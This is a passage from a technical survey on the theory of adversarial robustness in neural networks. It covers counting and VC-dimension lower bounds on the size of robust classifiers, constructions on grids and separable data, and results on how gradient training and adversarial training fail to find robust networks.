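The argument so far leaves open whether a smaller network could get 60% of the strings right. Any fixed labeling agrees with a random g on about half of the strings, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that it agrees on more than 51% is at most exp(−0.0002 · 2ⁿ). So for almost every g, a network can get more than 51% right only if its architecture can produce an enormous number of labelings. For n = 100, this means that every ten-layer network with fewer than 10²³ parameters has a robust error of at least 49% for almost every g. This holds however the units are connected, since the choice of connections adds comparatively few possibilities.

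The same kind of counting argument applies to circuits of logic gates. There are at most (16(s + n)²)ˢ circuits with s two-input gates, so most functions need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates.

Exponential size is also sufficient. After rounding the bits, a network can use one ReLU for each string with g(z) = 1, which comes to O(n2ⁿ) parameters. (Nakkiran states the lower bound for algorithms running in time 2^O(n). Taken literally this would include the lookup table, so the constant in the exponent has to be small.)

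### Easy but fragile features

Nakkiran describes the first coordinate as an "easy but fragile" feature. A robust classifier has to solve the underlying problem, but a standard classifier can use this feature instead, so high clean accuracy is not evidence that the problem is easy.

In the formal version of the construction, Nakkiran replaces the single fragile coordinate with n pairs of numbers, so that no coordinate stands out. The first number aᵢ of each pair is uniform on [0, 1], and the second is aᵢ + 2δg(z), wrapped around at 1. Each bit of z also becomes a pair, with a gap of 0 or 1/2, so every coordinate of the input is uniform on [0, 1]. The label is visible only as a gap of 2δ within the pairs. The adversary closes the gap by moving both numbers towards each other by δ. Random noise of the same size widens it in about half of the pairs, so a simple rule that looks for at least one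 gap of 2δ or more still has an error of at most about 2⁻ⁿ.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, give an example without an added giveaway. They take a random linear code, a set of bit strings that is closed under addition modulo 2. One class consists of the codewords and the other of the codewords with every bit flipped. Solving linear equations tells the two apart perfectly. If the adversary flips a tenth of the bits at random, the equations no longer hold, and the classifier has to recognize noisy codewords. A slow robust rule exists because the classes are far enough apart. No efficient one exists if a certain cryptographic assumption holds. The assumption is unproven, but similar ones are widely used.

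Real images also have fragile features, as this mechanism requires. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports directions in image space that contain only a tiny part of the variation between images but are enough for high clean accuracy. A small perturbation can erase the information in these directions. The paper does not show the other half of the mechanism, that classifying by the remaining information takes a larger network. It argues instead that doing so takes more data, using a theorem with the same structure as Nakkiran's second construction.

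That reuse points to a limit of the second construction. A learner that isn't given g must see a large share of the 2ⁿ strings, so a lack of robustness could come from too little data as well as from too few parameters. The first construction separates these explanations better, because rounding makes the task easy to learn and only the restriction to linear rules prevents robustness. However, its robust rule is only slightly more complex than its accurate one.

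Later papers apply the idea to training. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, prove that fitting training data robustly requires more capacity than ordinary fitting. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) considers networks of a fixed size that can fit the training data well but not some slightly perturbed copy of the data. The paper argues that training such networks to minimize ordinary error favours simple features over complex robust ones and leads to low robustness.

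### Is the hard function realistic?

A random g has no structure, whereas the labels of photographs depend on shapes, textures and parts. Nakkiran raises this objection and concedes that such a distribution is "unlikely to appear in Nature". However, the argument only requires g to be hard for the classifiers under consideration. For instance, g could be a function that neural networks up to a certain size cannot compute better than by guessing, but that somewhat larger networks can compute. Degwekar and colleagues say more generally that the argument works for any "efficient" class of classifiers and a larger class, provided some function in the larger class is hard on average for the efficient one.

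If g takes exponential time to compute, it is hard to see how nature could produce correctly labelled examples. Degwekar and colleagues therefore use a one-way permutation f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, and a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x but hard to guess from f(x). Whoever generates the data picks x first, then computes f(x) and b(x). The classifier receives f(x) in encoded form and must determine b(x) from it once the adversary has erased the giveaway. They consider the noisy codewords an even more natural task, though they call this judgment subjective.

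The reply makes the example more plausible but weakens its conclusion. If g is only slightly too complex for current networks, somewhat larger networks will be robust, and robustness no longer requires exponential size. Human vision also gives a reason to doubt that images contain anything as hard to compute as a random function. Nakkiran cites human vision as evidence that robust rules exist, but a human brain is finite and recognizes objects quickly, so it is equally evidence that a robust rule of manageable complexity exists.

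Yang and colleagues trained some networks on the test images as well as the training images, but those networks do not settle the question, because robust memorization takes few parameters here too. A network with O(Nn) nonzero parameters can robustly memorize N examples of the second construction, even when g is random and every network of that size fails on new strings.

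## Linearly separable data that need an exponentially large robust network

In Nakkiran's second construction, the hard part of the input is a string of bits, so the distance between the classes is fixed. Li and colleagues adapted the idea to the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, where the classes can be any distance 2ε apart. They proved that the smallest robust ReLU network can be exponentially large in d even when a single hyperplane separates the classes. This is the strongest result supporting the view that network size limits robustness.

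### Separation alone leaves the clean task hard

Their paper first proves a simpler statement, Theorem 3.4, in which no adversary appears. Suppose that for any two sets A and B in the cube that are at least 2ε apart, some ReLU network with at most n parameters has zero clean error. Then n is at least of order

(2ε)^(−d/2) / √(d log(1/(2ε))).

For the proof in the ℓ∞ norm, take all points of the cube whose coordinates are multiples of 2ε. With 2ε = 0.2, each coordinate has the six possible values 0, 0.2, …, 1, which makes 6ᵈ points. Two different grid points differ by at least 2ε in some coordinate, so the classes A and B are at least 2ε apart however the grid is divided between them. By assumption, some network of size n classifies every point correctly for each such division, so networks of size n can produce every labeling of the grid. Their VC dimension must therefore be at least the number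 of grid points. It is also at most of order n² log n, because a network with n parameters has no more than n useful layers, so n² log n must be at least of the order of the number of grid points. With constants dropped, the formula gives about 4 million parameters for d = 21 and 10²⁷² for d = 784.

Ordinary networks of moderate size classify photographs well, so photographs can't be like the worst case of Theorem 3.4. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion and warn that real datasets may have structure that the theorem ignores. They then ask whether robust classification still requires a large network when the clean task is easy, and they choose about the easiest one, classifying linearly separable data.

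### The theorem for linearly separable classes

Their main result is Theorem 4.3. Fix a small ε and either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. Then there are a size N of order (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) and a universal constant C > 0 with the following property. For every ρ between 0 and 1, there exist two linearly separable sets A and B in [0, 1]ᵈ, at least 2ε apart, such that under every μ-balanced distribution on A ∪ B, every ReLU network with at most N parameters has robust error at least Cμ against an adversary of radius δ = ρε.

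A distribution on n points is μ-balanced if each point has probability at least μ/n. The uniform distribution has μ = 1, and the proof allows C = 1/10, so under the uniform distribution every network up to size N has robust error at least 10%.

The sets are chosen before the network, so there is one dataset that no small network can classify robustly, whatever its weights and connections. But the sets are chosen after ρ, so a different radius may require a different dataset.

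The clean task on such data is easy to learn as well as to represent. By Theorem 4.4, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a hyperplane with clean error at most β from on the order of d/β² random examples. The proof is standard: convex optimization finds a hyperplane that makes no training errors. Hyperplanes in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so with N examples the training error and clean error of any hyperplane differ by at most order √(d/N). For d = 784 and β = 5%, d/β² is about 310,000 examples, again with constants dropped.

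### A grid on both sides of a hyperplane

The construction is simplest in the ℓ∞ norm. Let K = ⌊1/(2ε)⌋. The first d − 1 coordinates each take one of the values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1, which gives a grid of K^(d−1) positions that are at least 1/K ≥ 2ε apart. An arbitrary labeling φ assigns +1 or −1 to each position. The last coordinate is 1/2 + ε₀ where φ is +1 and 1/2 − ε₀ where φ is −1, for some tiny ε₀ ≤ δ.

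The two classes lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane where the last coordinate equals 1/2, so a linear rule with one weight and one bias has zero clean error. The classes are also at least 2ε apart because points with different labels sit at different grid positions. The last coordinate adds nothing to this distance.

The adversary sets the last coordinate of every point to 1/2, a change of only ε₀. A robust network must still give each moved point its original label, but the moved points differ only in their grid positions, so the network must reproduce φ.

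For d = 2, 2ε = 0.2, ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one such dataset is

(0.2, 0.51), (0.4, 0.49), (0.6, 0.51), (0.8, 0.51), (1, 0.49),

with labels +1, −1, +1, +1, −1. The rule that compares the second coordinate with 0.5 is right on all five points, and the adversary can push every one of them across the line, so its robust error is 1. A robust network has to change sign three times along the line at height 0.5. That is cheap for five points, but with d = 21 there are 5²⁰ positions, about 95 trillion, and φ can be any labeling of them.

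Theorem 4.3 is thus Theorem 3.4 in d − 1 dimensions with one extra coordinate, which contains the label until the adversary erases it. Degwekar and colleagues trace this trick to Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn. They use it with an error-correcting code, which keeps the classes far apart as the grid does here.

For the ℓ2 norm, Li and colleagues replace the grid with a packing, a set of points that are pairwise at least 2ε apart, and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. The largest such packing has exponentially many points, because balls of radius 2ε around them cover the (d − 1)-dimensional cube and each ball has volume at most a constant times (2ε)^(d−1).

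The rounding in K needs a small correction. If 1/(2ε) is not a whole number, K^(d−1) is smaller than (2ε)^(−(d−1)) by a factor that grows exponentially with d. At 2ε = 0.737, the distance Yang and colleagues measured between the classes of MNIST, K is 1 and the grid is a single point. Starting the grid at 0, as in the proof of Theorem 3.4, solves both problems. Each coordinate then has at least two values whenever 2ε ≤ 1, and at the MNIST separation the grid has 2⁷⁸³ positions. The large distances between real classes therefore do not rule out the construction.

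### From free labels to parameters

Suppose first that the networks must have zero robust error. If networks with at most M parameters can achieve this for every φ, they can produce every labeling of K^(d−1) points. A VC bound would then give a lower bound on M if all the networks had the same architecture, but networks for different labelings may have different architectures.

Li and colleagues therefore construct an enveloping network that contains all of them. It has M − 1 hidden layers of M units each, and every unit is connected to the whole previous layer, so it has about M³ parameters. To obtain a particular smaller network, they set the weights it does not use to zero. If the smaller network has fewer layers, the spare layers copy its values forward, which ReLUs do exactly because hidden-layer outputs are never negative.

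The VC dimension of a ReLU architecture is at most of order the square of its parameter count, which here is (M³)² = M⁶. So M⁶ must be at least of order K^(d−1), and taking sixth roots gives the exponent 1/6: M must be at least of order K^((d−1)/6).

Dropping constants and setting 2ε = 0.2 gives a bound of about 200 parameters for d = 21, which is fewer than almost any network in use has. The bound doesn't pass a billion parameters until d = 79. For d = 784 it is about 10⁹¹, far more than any computer could store.

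Most of this weakness comes from the enveloping network, which is much larger than the networks it contains. The sharper bound of Bartlett and colleagues, with VC dimension of order WL log W for W parameters and L layers, already improves the exponent to almost 1/4, since the enveloping network has W = M³ but only L = M. Counting each architecture separately avoids the enveloping network altogether. There are at most about (M + d)^(2M) ways to connect M parameters, and by the growth bound of Bartlett and colleagues, each architecture produces at most (4enM)^(M²) labelings of n points. The number of architectures is negligible by comparison, so M² log₂(4enM) must be at least about n = K^(d−1). The exponent is then 1/2, up to a logarithmic factor, as in Theorem 3.4.

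| Method | Limit on the number of freely labeled points | Smallest M, d = 21 | Smallest M, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enveloping network, VC dimension of order W² | M⁶ | about 200 | 10⁹¹ |
| Enveloping network, VC dimension of order WL log W | M⁴ log M³ | about 1,400 | 10¹³⁶ |
| Each architecture counted separately | M² log₂(4enM) | about 1.2 million | 10²⁷² |

The first two rows omit constants, and the last row includes them. By the last row's count, a billion parameters are too few when d is 30 or more.

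The dataset is much larger than any of these networks. For d = 784 it has 5⁷⁸³ points, or about 10⁵⁴⁷. This is too many to store, so any training set would contain only a tiny fraction of them, but the theorem applies even to weights chosen with full knowledge of φ.

### Allowing a tenth of the points to fail

The argument so far rules out only perfect robustness. A network that is wrong on a few points does not reproduce φ exactly, so networks of size M need not produce every labeling of the grid. Li and colleagues count the same objects in two ways to extend the argument to networks that make a few errors.

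For example, suppose that for each of the 1,024 labelings of ten points, some network classifies at least nine points correctly. Nine points contain 126 subsets of five, so each labeling gives at least 126 correctly classified subsets, or 129,024 over all labelings. The same subset with the same labels can be counted up to 32 times, because the other five points can be labeled in 32 ways. There are therefore at least 129,024/32 = 4,032 different labeled subsets. Ten points have 252 subsets of five, so a subset appears on average with at least 4,032/252 = 16 different labelings, and at least one subset must appear with 16 or more of its 32 possible labelings.

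If the robust error is at most α, the same count over subsets of size V = n/2 of the n points yields a subset on which the networks produce at least (2(1 − 2α))^V labelings, which is 1.6^V for α = 0.1. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a family with VC dimension k produces at most (eV/k)^k labelings of V points when k is at most V. For k = V/10 this limit is about 1.39^V, which is less than 1.6^V. The VC dimension of the enveloping network is therefore at least V/10, or K^(d−1)/20, which differs from the zero-error bound only in the constant.

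So for some φ, every network below the bound fails on at least a tenth of the points. Under a μ-balanced distribution, each of these points has probability at least μ/n, so the robust error is at least μ/10.

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) gives a shorter counting argument and extends the theorem from linear rules to any clean classifier of polynomial size. If the networks can match every labeling on all but at most a tenth of the n points, then each of the 2ⁿ labelings must be that close to some pattern the networks can produce. At most about 2^(0.47n) labelings are that close to any one pattern, so the networks must produce at least 2^(0.53n) patterns. For d = 21, a robust error of 10% therefore still takes more than 800,000 parameters. The argument works for any error below one half, so for large d, every network of less than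 exponential size does hardly better than guessing on some labeling of the grid.

### Would another architecture escape?

The proof uses only one fact about ReLU networks, the upper bound on their VC dimension. Theorem 4.5 therefore covers every family of models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Li and colleagues give networks with sigmoid or piecewise polynomial activation functions as examples. The VC dimension has to reach K^(d−1)/20, so if models with n parameters have VC dimension at most of order n^q, then n must be at least of order K^((d−1)/q).

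The theorem applies directly to many common designs. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues hold for networks with connections that skip layers, such as residual networks. A convolutional network is a ReLU network in which many connections share a weight. Sharing weights cannot increase the number of labelings the network can produce, so a convolutional network needs at least as many connections as the theorem requires parameters. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, can be written as a small ReLU network.

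Some families have a VC dimension that is not polynomial in the number of parameters. The sine rule sgn(sin(ax)) is one of them, but only because its single parameter a can have unlimited precision. On a computer, precision is limited. A model with n 32-bit parameters has at most 2^(32n) settings, whatever its architecture, so it can produce every possible labeling of at most 32n points. For d = 21 and 2ε = 0.2, zero robust error on every labeling therefore requires at least 5²⁰/32 parameters, or about 3 trillion. The ReLU bounds are much lower because they allow for networks that store many labels in the digits of a single weight.

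No architecture of moderate size works for all labelings, so anyone who claims that a new architecture avoids the exponential size must mean that it works for the labelings that occur in practice.

### Which labelings are hard?

The theorem shows that some labeling φ is hard, and the counting argument shows that almost all of them are. If φ is chosen at random, then almost certainly no small network can classify the data robustly. But the labels of photographs are not random, and a labeling that looks very irregular can still need only a small network.

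In a checkerboard labelling, φ depends on whether the sum of the grid indices is even or odd, so every step to a neighbouring position changes the label. A network can undo the attack by applying a piecewise linear function to each coordinate that is 0 around the even positions, 1 around the odd ones, and changes in the gaps between them. With K = 5, this takes 8 ReLUs per coordinate. The network then adds up the results and uses the sawtooth built from repeated hat functions to determine whether the total is odd. For d = 784, about 19,000 parameters are enough to label all 5⁷⁸³ points robustly.

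The same idea works for any φ that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute. Since δ < ε, the perturbed versions of two different grid values never overlap, and a network can restore each of the first d − 1 coordinates to its grid value with a few ReLUs per value. It can then simulate a logic circuit, because σ(a + b − 1) computes "a and b" for two bits and 1 − a computes "not a". Every polynomial-time algorithm has a circuit of polynomial size for each input length, so the robust network also has polynomial size. Exponential size is therefore necessary only when no polynomial-time algorithm can compute φ from the grid position.

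This also explains why the proof never exhibits a hard labeling. In *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) studied what it would take to prove such bounds for functions that an algorithm can compute. They too use counting to prove a superpolynomial lower bound, for a function with Lipschitz constant 1 and networks whose weights have polynomially many bits, but they do not know whether any algorithm computes that function in exponential time. Proving a superpolynomial bound for a function that is computable in exponential time would show that some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size circuits. Whether such a problem exists is a famous open question in complexity theory.

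For functions computable in polynomial time, the obstacle to proving lower bounds appears at much smaller network sizes. Vardi and colleagues show that a proof that some such function with a moderate Lipschitz constant needs more than order d log² d units would settle another old question, about the power of circuits made of simple threshold units. So if people label images by a procedure that a computer could carry out quickly, there is little hope of proving with current mathematics that the robust version of that task needs a large network.

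Li and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that trained networks have low robust accuracy because of their limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. Theorem 4.3 supports this conjecture less than its setting suggests. Linear separability was meant to represent the structure of real labels, but in the construction all of that structure is in the one coordinate that the adversary erases, and φ has none. For the conjecture to hold, whatever still determines an image's label after an adversary has removed the fragile clues would have to be too complex for current networks. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about images, and the theorem doesn't bear on it. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues ask which reasonable assumptions would allow robust networks of polynomial size. For data on a grid, one such assumption is that a fast algorithm can compute the label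 from the grid position.

### How thin the linear margin is

Each point lies only ε₀ from the separating hyperplane, where ε₀ is at most δ, so there is no wide empty band along the hyperplane. Points of different classes are still 2ε apart because they lie far from each other in directions parallel to it.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, use a stronger condition. They call a distribution linearly r-separable if some linear classifier has zero robust error against an adversary of radius r. A linearly δ-separable distribution therefore has a robust rule with only d + 1 parameters, so Theorem 4.3 can hold only for data on which every linear classifier has nonzero robust error at radius δ.

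The paper's proof sketch lets ε₀ be arbitrarily small, while the full proof sets it equal to δ, so the linear rule there withstands every adversary whose radius is even slightly below δ. Li and colleagues say that their bound holds for an arbitrarily small perturbation radius. This is true in the sense that each radius has its own hard dataset, but no single one of these datasets is hard at every radius, because the linear rule becomes robust once the radius falls below ε₀.

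It is hard to tell from experiments whether a thin margin is realistic. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues had 0% accuracy under attack, so almost every test image lay within δ of its decision boundary. But another network of the same size might leave a wider margin.

### How widely the data must spread

The bound on the robust error is proportional to μ, so it is useful only if the distribution gives substantial weight to the whole grid. If the data occupy just m of the positions, a network with on the order of md parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can memorize them robustly. A million 32-bit parameters can in principle store at most 32 million unrelated labels. The number of separate places where the label is unrelated to the labels elsewhere determines how large the network must be.

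Pal and colleagues object more generally that impossibility results about robustness may assume too little about the data to apply to natural images. They prove that robustness is possible only for concentrated data. Suppose the data lie in the d-dimensional unit ball and a classifier is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size δ on most examples of a class. The ball of radius δ around each of these examples must lie in the region with that label, so the examples must lie in what is left of the region after a layer of thickness δ is removed from its boundary. In high dimensions, almost all of the region's volume is in that layer, and the rest is at most e^(−δd) of the total. For d = 784 and δ = 0.1, this fraction is about 10⁻³⁴.

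The objection applies to theorems that assume a spread-out density, but the hard dataset of Theorem 4.3 meets the condition because a finite set of points has volume zero. The dataset also meets the stronger condition under which Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, since its classes are 2ε apart. Concentration in volume therefore guarantees that a robust rule exists, but not that a small network can represent it.

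A better measure for network size is the covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover the data. A ball of radius less than ε contains at most one grid position, so covering the hard dataset takes K^(d−1) such balls. For data on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the covering number grows exponentially with k instead of d, and Li and colleagues prove corresponding bounds on network size.

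## Third view: training and data, not network size, are the obstacle

When the data form a few tight clusters that lie far apart, a few balls cover them, so a small network can be robust. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that ordinary training on such data still leads to a network that can be fooled by perturbations much smaller than those a robust network would withstand. Results of this kind support the view that robust networks of moderate size often exist but training does not find them.

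### One unit per cluster

In their setting there are m equally likely clusters, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The centres c₁, …, cₘ have length √d, and each point is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s ≤ 1 in every coordinate. The centres must be nearly orthogonal and not too numerous. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two centres, the exact condition is

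m(p + 4s√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4s√d ln d + 1)/10.

For d = 10,000, orthogonal centres and s = 0.01, this allows 26 clusters. For s = 1, d must be about 1.4 million to allow even two, so at realistic dimensions the theorem covers only very tight clusters.

Take d = 10,000, s = 0.01 and 25 orthogonal centres. Each centre has length 100 and two centres are 141 apart, so ε is about 71. The network

f(x) = Σ yⱼ σ(4cⱼ·x/d − 2)

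has one unit per cluster. At the centre cⱼ, the input to unit j is 4 − 2 = 2 and the input to every other unit is −2, so only unit j is active and f has the right sign. Each unit's weight vector has length 4/√d = 0.04, so a perturbation of ℓ2 length t changes each input by at most 0.04t. Until t reaches 50, unit j stays active and the others stay at zero. With about 250,000 parameters, this network therefore withstands perturbations of a centre up to length √d/2, which is ρ = 0.71. For noisy points the theorem guarantees √d/8.

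### What gradient flow finds instead

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Frei and colleagues apply it to two-layer ReLU networks of any width, with the logistic or the exponential loss. Earlier work by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, extended by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, showed that once the average training loss falls below 1/N, the weights grow without bound but their direction converges. The limit is a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of the squared parameters while keeping yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every training example. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.

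Suppose at least a fixed share of the clusters has each label, and N is at least m ln² d (about 2,100 in the example) but at most polynomial in d. Then, for large d, every such stationary point very probably has low clean error, but a perturbation of length O(√(d/m)) changes the predicted label of almost every new example. The perturbation is a multiple of Σ yⱼcⱼ, with the sign chosen to oppose the example's label. Apart from its sign, it depends only on the data distribution, so the same perturbation works on nearly all inputs and on every network gradient flow might reach.

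The mechanism can be seen in a linear rule with weight vector w = Σ yⱼcⱼ/d, which gives each centre the score +1 or −1, as its label requires. With 25 clusters, the length of w is √(25/10,000) = 0.05, so a perturbation of length 20 can bring the score to zero, while the network with one unit per cluster withstands perturbations of length 50. The linear rule is sensitive to movement in all 25 cluster directions, so an adversary can combine small steps in all of them. Near a data point, the robust network is sensitive to movement in only one direction. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained networks, although nonlinear, are also sensitive to all m cluster directions.

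Minimizing the sum of squared parameters favours this kind of averaging. A network with two units, one for the sum of the positive centres and one for the sum of the negative centres, can give every centre a score of ±1 with half that sum equal to about 0.07. For the robust network, rescaled to give the same scores, the figure is about 31, because its biases and output weights are large even though its other weights are small. The comparison is only an illustration, since the theorem covers all stationary points and not just the network with the smallest sum.

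The loss of robustness grows with the number of clusters, m. With m fixed, training by gradient flow reduces robustness by at most a constant factor. With s = 1 and m of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, a perturbation of order d^(1/4) is enough to change the trained network's classification, compared with order √d for the robust network. With very tight clusters, m can be almost as large as d, and a perturbation of nearly constant length is enough. Frei and colleagues point out that the nearest-neighbour rule is more robust than the trained network here, since it withstands perturbations of order √d when clusters are tight.

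Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had proved the same kind of result for the training points. They take N nearly orthogonal points of length √d, where N is at most about d/(3(1 + m)) and m is the largest absolute inner product between two different points. A two-layer network with one unit per point classifies all of them correctly, even under perturbations of order √d. Gradient flow instead reaches a network for which a single perturbation of order √(d/N) causes errors on every training point. If N is of order d and the inner products stay bounded, this perturbation has constant length. Ordinary training can therefore fail to memorize the training points robustly even when a network of size O(Nd) can do so, which means the failure is not always one of generalization. The theorem requires fewer points than input coordinates,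 but in the paper's experiments the same perturbation also changed almost all labels in much larger datasets.

Making the network wider does not help in either theorem. But both theorems concern ordinary training, which does not reward robustness. They can help explain why a CIFAR-10 network trained this way scores 0% under attack, but not why an adversarially trained network scores far worse on new images than on its training images.

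### Changing the activation or the labels

If averaging is the problem, training that keeps the clusters apart should restore robustness. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed replacing the ReLU with a power of it, so that a unit with weights w computes σ(w·x)ᵖ/‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹. For an input of length 1, this equals the ReLU value times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. A unit that points at the average of 13 orthogonal centres has a cosine of only 0.28 with each, so for p = 3 its response to each centre shrinks to 8% of the ReLU value. A unit that points at a single centre keeps its full response to that centre.

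The power p also weakens attacks that spread over many clusters. Suppose there are 13 positive and 12 negative clusters, with centres rescaled to length 1. An adversary moves a positive centre a total distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the 12 negative centres, which is 0.144 along each. In the averaging ReLU network, the positive side still contributes 1, but the negative side contributes 12 × 0.144 = 1.73, so the label changes. With one unit per cluster and p = 3, the negative side contributes only 12 × 0.144³ = 0.04, so the label stays the same.

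Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow finds the averaging network when the activation is an ordinary ReLU, and the network with one direction per cluster when p ≥ 3. Their later paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025), proves the second part for every p > 2. For tight clusters, the trained network withstands nearly every perturbation shorter than √2/2, half the distance between two centres, so ρ can come close to 1. No classifier can do substantially better, and the training uses no adversarial examples. Not every change of architecture gives this robustness. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with the tanh activation and a linear classifier all failed to become similarly robust.

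The proof assumes that, when training starts, every cluster centre has at least one unit clearly closer to it than to the other centres of its class. Random starting weights do not satisfy this condition in high dimensions, although training from them worked in the paper's experiments. The proof also assumes squared loss and very small starting weights. Adversarial examples can remain if the starting weights are large.

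Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the ReLU half of the conjecture for gradient descent with a finite number of steps, training only the first layer. The finite number of steps matters because gradient flow can approach its limiting direction extremely slowly. In their theorem, every positive unit ends up close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and every negative unit close to a multiple of the sum of the negative centres. The theorem makes the demanding assumption that d is at least of order m¹⁰, so ten clusters would require about ten billion coordinates, ignoring constants.

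Li, Pan and colleagues keep the ReLU and change the labels. If each training example is labelled with its cluster instead of just its class, gradient descent learns one cluster centre per unit, and the resulting two-class rule withstands perturbations of order √d. They also construct a fragile network that fits all the cluster labels, so robustness depends on gradient descent finding the robust network as well as on the finer labels.

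They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging the ten classes into two groups of five, and on MNIST by labeling digits as odd or even. Residual networks trained on all ten labels were more robust on the two-class task than networks trained on two labels. But ten labels are far from enough on real images, since the CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues that scored 0% under attack was trained on all ten.

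### A theorem about training that is also about size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, present their main theorem as a reason why deep learning produces unstable networks even though stable ones exist. They construct classification tasks on [0, 1]ᵈ and fix an architecture with hidden layers of N₁, …, N_(L−1) units. They then draw a number n of training and validation points that is at least a constant times

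q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1) ⋯ (N_(L−1) + 1)]^(3/2).

With high probability, some network with this architecture labels every point correctly. But for every network with this architecture, there are arbitrarily small perturbations that change at most two coordinates. Each of these perturbations makes the output wrong by at least ½ on the same set of at least q points. A network with a different architecture is correct on a small ball around every point.

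The middle claim is a lower bound on network size. It holds for all weights, so no training method can avoid it. A layer of Nᵢ units can cut each linear piece of a function on a line into at most Nᵢ + 1 pieces, so the product in the condition limits how many pieces the network can form along a line. Bastounis and colleagues themselves say that the stable network must grow with the dataset. The theorem therefore supports the second view more than the third.

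The theorem has little bearing on perturbations of a fixed size, because it guarantees the stable network only for a radius of order 1/n⁴ at most. The radius shrinks because points of different classes move closer together as the sample grows. With one hidden layer of 100 units and q = 1, the condition requires about 1,000 points, ignoring the constant, and the radius is then about 10⁻¹². The share of points on which the network must fail also shrinks as the sample grows. With a billion points, the same network must fail on about 10,000 of them, or one in 100,000.

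A second theorem in the same paper fits the third view better. It shows that, for some standard training problems, a network that nearly minimizes the loss exists, but no randomized algorithm can compute one with probability above one half.

### Low robust error on the training set only

Adversarial training does reward robustness, but robustness on the training data can fail to carry over to test data. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues stayed accurate on clean test images, but it withstood attacks on most training images and on fewer than half of the test images. The gap can also widen during training. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training improves the robust training loss but worsens performance under attack on test data.

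Li and Li ask why clean accuracy carries over to new images while robustness does not. Part of their answer is that a network with this combination needs relatively few parameters. Suppose the classes are separated, ρ < 1, and a network g with polynomially many parameters has low clean error but high robust error. Li and Li use g everywhere except in a ball of radius δ around each training point, where they output that point's correct label instead. Each ball needs one ball indicator, so the whole network has a polynomial in d plus Õ(Nd) parameters, where the tilde hides logarithms.

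A sum is enough to do this. Clip g to values between −1 and 1, which takes two ReLUs, and let Iᵢ be the indicator that equals 1 within δ of the training point xᵢ and 0 beyond 2ε − δ. Then set

f(x) = g(x) + 2 Σ yᵢ Iᵢ(x).

At a perturbed version of a training point with label +1, the indicator around that training point adds 2. The indicators around points with label −1 are zero there, because those points are at least 2ε − δ away. So f is at least −1 + 2 = 1, and the robust training error is zero. At an unperturbed new point, only indicators from its own class can be active, so they never make a correct answer from g wrong. Away from the training points, f equals g, so an adversary can fool f there as easily as g.

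Li and Li compare this upper bound with their Theorem 4.7, which extends the exponential lower bound from linear rules to any clean network of polynomial size. In the worst case, a clean network is small, a clean network that also memorizes its training set robustly is somewhat larger, and a truly robust one is exponentially large. They suggest that this ordering may push adversarial training towards memorization. This part of their paper supports the second view, though again only for the hardest labelings.

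### Three stages of adversarial training

The other half of Li and Li's paper supports the third view, because training fails to find a tiny robust rule that exists for the data it studies. Each input consists of several patches. One patch is the signal, αyw, where w is a fixed unit vector, y is the label and α is the signal's strength. The other patches contain Gaussian noise orthogonal to w. The adversary may change only the signal patch and only along w, by up to δ, which is just below α. If a patch has d′ coordinates, the attack leaves about 1/√d′ of the signal, up to logarithmic factors.

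Summing w·x over all patches gives exactly αy, because the noise contributes nothing. The sum still has the right sign after the attack, so a linear rule with one weight per input coordinate has zero robust error. This holds only for the restricted adversary. If the signal can be in different patches, inputs from different classes can be only about √2·α apart, and an unrestricted adversary with a radius close to α could move them to the same point.

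Li and Li train a two-layer convolutional network whose activation is the qth power of the ReLU, with q odd and at least 3. They minimize a weighted average of the losses on clean and attacked examples, and prove that training goes through three stages.

The network first learns the signal. The best-aligned unit's component along w grows faster and faster until it reaches order 1/α. Clean examples then have scores of order 1 and small loss.

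Then this growth almost stops. Attacked examples still have a high loss, but they contain too little of the signal to move the weights much towards w. With patches of 100 coordinates and q = 3, the attack reduces the signal to a tenth and its contribution to the score to a thousandth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In the last stage, the network learns the noise. The adversary never changes the noise patches, so the noise in a training example identifies it even under attack. The weights' components along these noise vectors grow until the network classifies every attacked training example correctly.

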